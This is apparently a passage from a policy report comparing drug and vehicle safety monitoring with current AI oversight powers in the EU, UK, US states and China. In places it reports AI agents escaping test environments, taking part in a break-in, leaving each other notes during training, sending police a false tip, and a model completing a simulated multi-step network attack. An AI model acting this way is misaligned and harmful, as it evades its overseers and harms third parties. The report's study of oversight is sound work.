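Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, so what the FDA learned usually changed how doctors used a medicine without removing it from the market. The study can't show how many harmful medicines the FDA's review kept out, because it covered only medicines that had passed. It also can't show how many harms the FDA still hasn't noticed.

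Safety events were about 2.2 times as frequent among medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants for serious diseases on early evidence of benefit, as among other medicines. They were 1.9 times as frequent among medicines that the FDA approved close to its deadline, but less than half as frequent among those it reviewed in under 200 days. A fast review may mean that the evidence was clear. The result for near-deadline approvals is more worrying for AI, because the American AI Security Act would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. But Downing and colleagues found only an association, and the FDA may have taken longest over the medicines that were hardest to judge.

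A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs with accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That figure isn't comparable with the 32 per cent, because it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. If AI resembled cancer drugs in this respect, a government that released AI models on early evidence could expect to make corrections often but seldom withdraw a model.

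### How Sentinel queries records it doesn't hold

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send the FDA about 6 million reports of suspected side effects a year. These can reveal a suspicious cluster, but they can't show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't count the patients who took the medicine without trouble. The FDA therefore launched a second system, Sentinel, in May 2008, after Congress passed a drug safety law in 2007.

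Sentinel draws on the records of health insurers and other health organisations, which keep their own data and control who can use it. According to the Sentinel Initiative, a study has four steps:

1. The FDA sends a study design to an operations centre, which a research institute in Harvard's orbit leads.
2. The centre sends a program to the organisations that hold relevant records.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns results that don't identify patients.
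4. The centre combines the results and gives them to the FDA.

This works because every organisation first converts its records to the same format. As the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains, another program then checks whether any data is missing and whether the tables are consistent. Staff at the centre compare each update with the previous one and ask the organisation about anything odd. If a study needs individual patients' records, the organisations can send anonymised ones with only the essential details, according to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*.

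*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* used records from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme to study blood thinners in people with an irregular heartbeat. The analysis ran from December 2022 to August 2023, so answers can take months. Sentinel currently receives new data on about 138.7 million people, which is enough to study uncommon harms. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that 123 drug studies have contributed to FDA "regulatory actions or discussion" since 2016, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them changed a decision.

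*Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* reports that investigators often can't use Sentinel because its insurance claims lack clinical detail or leave out other possible causes of an illness. For example, a claim may not record whether a patient smokes. Independent researchers also can't start their own studies through the Sentinel Initiative, which makes it harder for outsiders to challenge the FDA's choice of questions.

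A statistics office could count security requests in much the same way, by writing a single program that every AI company runs on its own conversations. Comparing each month's results with the last would also help the office notice if a company had changed its classifier.

But the office would have to trust AI companies more than the FDA has to trust insurers. An insurer has little reason to make a drug company's medicine look safe, while an AI company would be running the program on records of its own product. The audits and sealed hardware described earlier would therefore matter more for AI than for Sentinel.

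An insurer's records also show both who took a medicine and who later went to hospital, but an AI company's logs don't show what users did with the answers. A closer equivalent to Sentinel would query hospitals' records as well as the AI company's logs to find out whether AI is harming hospitals.

### Counting crashes

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, some within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Six weeks later, the agency replaced the order with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which kept its substance. The amended order relies on NHTSA's existing power to demand reports under vehicle safety law, so the agency didn't have to wait for Congress to write rules for automated driving.

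NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off a moment earlier. The company must also report what it learns from a customer, a lawsuit or the news, even if it hasn't checked the facts.

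NHTSA amended the order again in 2023 and 2025. The latest version, in force since 16 June 2025, made reporting slower and simpler.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days |
| Less serious crash of an automated car | Report every crash monthly | Report monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or hit something |
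| Several companies share responsibility | Each reports | One reports, unless another knows something different |
| A month without crashes | Confirm that there is nothing to report | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline on the grounds that the agency often took several days to follow up a report, while companies had to keep staff available at weekends. The agency estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. It adds that most companies contact it at once about particularly noteworthy crashes. That is a reasonable defence for those companies, but the duty to report exists mainly for companies that would not contact the agency promptly on their own.

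NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that the figures have serious gaps. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes and its cars drove 20 million miles, while another reports 10 crashes and its cars drove 2 million. The second company had 5 crashes per million miles and the first had 2, but someone who saw only the published counts would think the second was safer.

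Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. A driverless taxi sends its operator detailed data, but the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A maker whose cars automatically transmit data can therefore appear to have more crashes than a competitor whose cars don't. First reports are often incomplete. Companies have to pass on new facts they learn but don't have to look for them.

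A requirement to report crashes also misses problems that don't involve a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars had repeatedly entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). If a car blocks an ambulance without a collision, the order doesn't require a report, even if the delay seriously harms the patient. NHTSA identified the pattern anyway, which is a reason for a monitoring body to accept complaints from the public as well as reports from companies.

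Five years of crash reports haven't yet led to a federal test that an automated driving system must pass. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. A month later, it announced a three-year project to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

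Some automated cars need government permission. The robotaxi company Zoox had to get a federal exemption because its vehicles don't meet parts of eight older standards, including those on brakes and rear visibility. NHTSA granted the exemption with conditions that the agency can update as the technology matures, which resembles a staged release. States can also require permits, as California does.

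### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first two reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that investigated for the company concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection. The firm found that they had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of telling officials about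 it.

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, with a plan to correct its failings and extra reporting for at least two years |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000, after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

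The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits probably did Cruise more harm. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, though it had other reasons, including cost.

The case supports compulsory reporting, because NHTSA could penalise Cruise for what it had omitted. It supports monitoring without approval less strongly, because California acted fastest and did so by suspending permits that Cruise needed to operate. Officials also had other ways to learn what had happened, from the injured woman, the emergency crew and the car's recording. If an AI company omitted something its agents had done inside its own network, there might be no outside evidence to contradict its report.

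### What carries over to AI

The FDA approves a medicine for stated conditions, so a trial can measure whether the medicine helps with them. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of uses to test. Testers could examine how well it finds flaws in hospital software without learning whether it deepens a distressed user's delusions. A government could still borrow the FDA's approach for a product with a narrow purpose, such as a model sold only for reading X-rays.

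A medicine also keeps the same composition for as long as it is on sale, so evidence from its tenth year still applies to the pill that the trials tested. Companies replace AI models much sooner. If a harm from the first version of ChatGPT took 4.2 years to come to light, as was typical in Downing and colleagues' study, it would emerge in early 2027, long after OpenAI had replaced that model. Cars that get software updates are a closer comparison. On NHTSA's form, companies report which version of the automated system a car was using, though they may ask the agency to keep this confidential. An AI incident report also needs to include the version, or officials won't know whether the model that caused the harm is still in use.

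Recalls would also work for AI models that run on a company's own computers, but not for models whose weights have been published. The company can replace such a model for everyone at once, which is easier than getting owners to bring in their cars.

Crash reporting carries over less well to AI. A crash happens at a definite time and place and usually leaves damage, so it is easier to recognise than AI's part in a break-in. People who use AI to cause harm may also try to avoid detection, which isn't a problem with drug side effects. AI incident reports would therefore probably be less complete than crash reports, which are already incomplete. A government could at least avoid the gap in NHTSA's data, which lack mileage, by requiring companies to report total use along with incidents.

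Penalties would also need adjusting. NHTSA can fine a company up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, which is roughly 0.014 per cent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026. A company of that size might prefer the fine to an embarrassing disclosure, unless officials could also suspend its product or prosecute it.

Monitoring has worked unevenly even where it is well established. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. They add that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that poorer countries lack the money to repair roads and replace unsafe vehicles. For AI, a report that several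 hospitals had suffered the same kind of attack would help only if someone had the authority and money to get the flaw fixed.

Medicines are a poor precedent for monitoring AI instead of approving it, because the FDA monitors medicines that it has already approved. The economic model of approval and withdrawal described earlier fits that system well. Cars are a better precedent, since federal monitoring largely takes the place of approval for them. But NHTSA can also compel reports, order recalls and punish companies that mislead it. A government that collected AI incident reports without similar powers would copy only part of that system.

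## Which public bodies can gather this evidence now?

As of December 2026, no public body can do for AI everything that NHTSA can do for cars. The European Commission comes closest, because it can demand information, test a model itself and seek the model's withdrawal. Britain's government testers depend on companies' consent. The United States divides its powers among several agencies and states, and China makes companies register many AI services before the public can use them.

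| Authority | What it can demand | At what point | Can it compel? | Can it restrict a model? | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its AI Office | Safety documents, incident reports, access for testing | Around release and afterwards; earlier is in dispute | Yes, with fines | Yes | Information requests in August and November 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Nothing | Before and after release, if the company agrees | No | No | Published test results and surveys |
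| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing | Before release if the company agrees; any time for open-weight models | No | No | Test results, including for Chinese models |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Testimony, documents, special reports | Once it opens a study or investigation | Yes | Only through a case or settlement | An investigation in progress |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety documents and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Before and after release | Yes | No power to approve releases | California's first public summary is due in 2027 |
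| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments, details of training data and algorithms | Before public release and afterwards | Yes | Yes | Lists of registered services |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do damage across the Union. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American order of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate would put Kimi K2.5 below even this threshold, although the Commission can add models below it to the group.

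Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that signed the code must also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put the model on the EU market, but they don't have to wait for the Office's approval.

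The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can start by asking for information, which the developer must supply (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. It can also ask for access to source code, and evaluate a model when its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). As a last resort, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

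A developer that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3 per cent is $1.2 billion, more than eight times the most that NHTSA can fine a car maker for a related series of violations.

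The AI Office sent its first requests within a month, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. The Office titled them "simple" requests, which is confusing because companies may ignore a simple request about some other kinds of AI system. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception.

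All the companies that received the safety questions answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

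Those are basic questions for an authority that already has a legal right to incident reports. Virkkunen gave part of the explanation when she said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI couldn't have reported the Hugging Face break-in promptly, because it connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face announced it. The AI Office has therefore done well to open other channels. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a route for companies that build on other companies' models.

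It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents in which a model escapes from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act applies here, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could tell the Commission that it has no power to demand answers about the incidents that worry it most.

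The Commission has asked for much less about ordinary use. In August it asked how companies monitor their models, not what the monitoring has found. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers do the monitoring themselves under the Code of Practice.

The Commission might struggle to demand, for example, a monthly count of the hospitals that depend on one model. Article 91 ties its requests to checking whether a developer complies with the Act, and a developer can comply no matter how many hospitals use its model. The scientific advisers have somewhat more scope, since they can ask the Commission to obtain information they need for their own work. They could argue that heavy dependence on one model was a systemic risk, but they would have to justify each request.

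The AI Office is at least trying to combine the information it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Office gave an advisory forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

### The United Kingdom

Parliament hasn't given AISI the power to order a company to do anything, so it can't demand access to a model or block one. Developers let it test their models because they want expert advice or good relations with the government, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else. Sanger describes Britain's institution as far larger and more powerful than the American one, but its influence depends on its staff and on companies' cooperation.

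In April 2026, AISI published its results for Mythos Preview on the simulated 32-step attack described earlier. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI, a public body with nothing to sell, had confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack by itself. Outsiders had no good way of learning this from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in how people saw its new model. AISI had also tried earlier models on the same network, so officials could compare the models without relying on each company's choice of test.

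Ten attempts are too few to show how often the model would succeed. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 per cent

An attacker might not get ten attempts against a real hospital. AISI's network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI didn't conclude that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. AISI found a dangerous ability under favourable conditions, which is a good reason to tell hospitals to strengthen their defences but weaker support for predicting a wave of successful attacks.

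The test also could not show whether anyone was using the model in this way. AISI has studied some kinds of use without any company's logs. In December 2025 it published a survey of more than 2,000 British adults, which found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or company during the previous year, and about 1 in 25 did so every day. This is useful evidence about dependence on chatbots, and AISI did not need anyone's permission to collect it.

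A developer that disliked AISI's findings could refuse to cooperate next time. AISI could then buy access as an ordinary customer, but only after release and with the model's safeguards switched on. It would learn less about what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards.

### American federal agencies

CAISI also tests closed models only by agreement. Its name changed after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the export-control bureau that took Fable 5 off the market, so its findings could quite quickly reach someone with the power to act. However, no published rule obliges the bureau to consult CAISI or explain any disagreement.

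The FTC, which protects consumers and competition, has stronger powers to obtain information. Section 6(b) of its founding law lets it order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, whose chatbots can act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children before release and monitor it afterwards.

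The FTC's power to order companies to describe their practices comes close to what a government would need to study AI in use. But each study is a separate project with its own questions, so the studies don't produce a regular series of figures. A study can also take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to describe how they handled people's data, and it published its report in September 2024.

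In its 2026 inquiry, the FTC is investigating possible wrongdoing by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). If the FTC establishes that a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, it can seek an order that changes the product. In 2021, for example, a settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. But the FTC would have to identify a breach of consumer law, and there might not be one if a model helps burglars without misleading its customers.

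### The state laws

State legislatures have been much busier than Congress. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states by July 2026. Only a few deal with severe harm from frontier models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their own models, which is one of the few duties that clearly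 apply before release.

SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

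The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage on that scale. Whether OpenAI had to report it would therefore depend largely on whether its agents' behaviour counted as deception that increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it didn't. A state that wants to learn from near misses would need a lower reporting threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

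Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An audit can uncover a weak safeguard before it causes an incident, so Illinois depends less than California on companies noticing their own failures.

A company may have to report the same event to several states, each on its own form. This is extra work for the company, but if the states compared the reports, they could catch a company that had left something out of one of them. California must keep the incident reports confidential and publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common among the companies that report them, but outsiders won't be able to identify the model involved.

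### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is 308 words long and voluntary. Each company agreed to:

1. set up controls that monitor its models, during training and in use, for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons;
2. have an internal team check that the controls work and fix problems;
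3. have an independent external auditor assess them;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord covers training, so its controls would apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which European law may not cover. The companies have agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to put minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They also aim to have each board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

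The auditors' findings go to the board committee. Crowell & Moring mentions no duty to share them with a government agency or the public. If an auditor concluded that a company's controls had failed, the official responsible for hospitals might never hear about it. A board can order changes quickly, but its members also have to consider the company's share price.

The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that the White House didn't directly answer when asked how the administration would monitor the accord. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, and the White House said that notifying it of such problems was "not optional". However, the accord is voluntary and doesn't create a legal duty to report them.

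Supporters of the accord think it gets safeguards working sooner than the alternatives. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said it was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that might never come. This is a fair argument against waiting for a treaty, but Congress could require the same audits and order the results sent to a public body. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, objects that the accord lacks even the specific guidance on tests and transparency that companies accepted under President Biden in 2023.

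### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and follows a model while staff are still developing it, whereas an auditor usually examines the work afterward. Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and Sanger compares them to the international inspectors who visit nuclear sites. An evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 could have asked why agents in training were leaving notes for one another, more than a month before they reached Hugging Face.

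Accounts differ on whether the accord promises such evaluators. Sanger reports that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. The summaries by Baker Botts and Crowell & Moring list only the external auditor. Separately, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic told the agency that it was bringing in independent evaluators.

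A right to blow the whistle does little for evaluators unless they know whom they may tell. If their contracts let them speak only to the company, they can improve its safeguards but can't warn anyone else. If they may go to a regulator, they need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over trade secrets. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warns that a company may put pressure on the evaluators it hires. METR's investigation of OpenAI in August shows that outsiders can work inside a company and still publish uncomfortable findings, but METR's investigators were there for six days and had no continuing job to lose.

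The European Commission could avoid part of this problem because it can appoint the experts itself under Article 92, and they would report to an authority that could restrict the model. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks for advice on embedded evaluations of the largest models. An earlier workshop led to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

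### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

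The board committees don't have to hold their first compliance reviews until 31 January. Unless they finish early, the Force will have to write its report without their findings. Clayton could ask the companies for the auditors' first results, but auditors who start at the end of December will have had only a few weeks to work.

The Force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. This could matter more than the report, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it. But Ferguson's position is awkward because he is responsible for an investigation of several AI companies while helping to lead a body whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

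The Justice Department has since created its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will pursue foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse American AI. Its investigators may learn much about serious misuse, but they select cases for prosecution, so their files won't show how common misuse is.

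### China

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, combine release restrictions with evidence gathering. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. By the end of March 2025, the administration had registered 346 services. Internal research doesn't require registration.

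A technical standard from 2024 illustrates what companies must assess. It required them to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so a company can learn more from them about whether its chatbot will offend the government than about whether it can attack a hospital.

After a service launches in China, officials can inspect it and ask for details of its training data and algorithms. A company that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must keep records and report the customer to the authorities. China therefore collects evidence about misuse that other governments mostly leave with companies, but it does so by identifying individuals. Opponents of government monitoring worry about this kind of identification in a country where political speech can be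 illegal.

### Few powers cover ordinary use

The official with the flaw-finding model would find an authority that could answer several of her questions, but almost no regular source of information on how people use the model.

| What she wants to know | Who could find out now |
|---|---|
| Can the model break into a network? | AISI or CAISI if the company agrees; the European Commission by order |
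| Has it been involved in a serious incident? | The AI Office and some American states, if someone notices and reports it |
| How does the company look for misuse? | The AI Office, which has asked |
| How many hospitals rely on it? | Nobody regularly |
| How many users asked it for help with a break-in, and how often did it refuse? | Nobody regularly; the FTC could ask in a special study |

Incident reports and safety documents are useful, but they don't replace regularly collected figures. A fall in reports could mean safer AI, fewer users or less reporting. The US Census Bureau's surveys are regular, but they don't record which models are in use or measure misuse.

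Lawmakers have some reason to prefer incident reports to usage data. An incident report concerns harm that has happened or a danger someone has recognised, whereas usage data covers millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The counts described earlier would remove much of that objection, since a statistics office could receive totals without receiving any conversations. None of the authorities in the comparison routinely receives such totals from the companies that run the models.

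### What an observing body would need

A body observing models before anyone restricts them would need enough staff to understand each model before its successor arrives. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, says model generations are weeks apart. The body would need security testers and statisticians, who are hard to hire on government pay. A power like the Commission's to bring in outside experts would help, but the body would still need its own staff who could recognise a poor evaluation.

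The body would need access that didn't depend on companies' goodwill. A law could require companies to supply a few standard counts every month and let the body inspect the underlying records if a count looked wrong. Because of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, the law should also cover models still in training or testing.

The body's independence would depend on who could dismiss its head, cut its budget or delay its findings. If companies pay for the work, they should pay a common levy, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. Crowell & Moring report that in October California enacted a process for validating auditors, which begins to address the related problem of who counts as competent.

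The body would also hold information that would be dangerous if it leaked. A leaked monthly count of security requests would embarrass a company, but a working attack on hospital software could help criminals the same day. The body should store the two separately, let few people see the attack, and tell the software's maker about the flaw before publishing anything. It could still publish the test result without the method.

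Finally, the findings have to reach someone with the power to act on them. This is easy for the European Commission, which both evaluates and restricts models, but the Commission then judges its own evidence. The observing body could instead send its findings to a separate authority that had to explain, in public where possible, why it did or did not act. Britain would need new legislation to do this, because no British authority has a general power to make a company withdraw a frontier model.

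## Can observation lead to action in time?

Even excellent evidence from a public body changes nothing unless someone accepts it and acts on it in time. The strongest objection to observing AI before restricting it is that both steps are slow, and that companies that stand to lose from restrictions can make them slower.

### The case against demanding evidence first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating will tend to neglect some risks altogether. They object to how lopsided governments' evidence is, not to evidence itself, and attribute the imbalance partly to AI companies deciding so much of what gets studied and published.

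In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published their causes, so outside researchers couldn't learn from what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in court. If nobody is required to record dangers, the evidence a government is waiting for may never exist.

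A good safety record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successful flights are compatible with a disaster risk as high as 28 per cent per flight.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules limit how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

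They list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and regular reports on how people use a model after release. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU required regular reports on use after release.

The distinction is useful, but some rules fit both categories. A rule that makes a company wait 30 days for an independent assessment governs how the company works, but it also delays the release. Some companies fear that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer where governments act on evidence and give their reasons, but it is less reassuring after the Fable 5 directive, which came without published reasons.

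### Are tobacco and oil fair comparisons?

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI to tobacco and oil companies' campaigns to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, examines the same two industries in more detail.

By 1954, an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1966, the first American regulation required only a mild warning on each packet. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts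 speculative.

Tobacco is a weak precedent for acting without evidence, because strong evidence already existed and the companies disputed it. It is a better precedent for making companies disclose what they know. Oil is closer to AI, because the companies' researchers predicted the damage before most of it happened. But those researchers could check their climate models against measured temperatures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise, object that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from AI as capable as people.

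Casper and colleagues also print three statements calling for more evidence, one each about tobacco, climate change and AI, and ask readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but someone who really lacked evidence would say much the same thing as someone who was stalling, so the resemblance doesn't show that the speaker on AI was wrong. Tobacco and oil are also well-known examples because the warnings about them proved right, and a fair test would include industries where the warnings didn't.

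AI companies don't behave quite like tobacco companies either. Bommasani and colleagues decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies, and note that many have published safety frameworks and acknowledged the need for transparency. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for stricter rules.

Still, AI companies control what outsiders may publish about them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers move faster. That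 may be a good reason, but the public must take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

### Where the two camps agree

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't list. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views.

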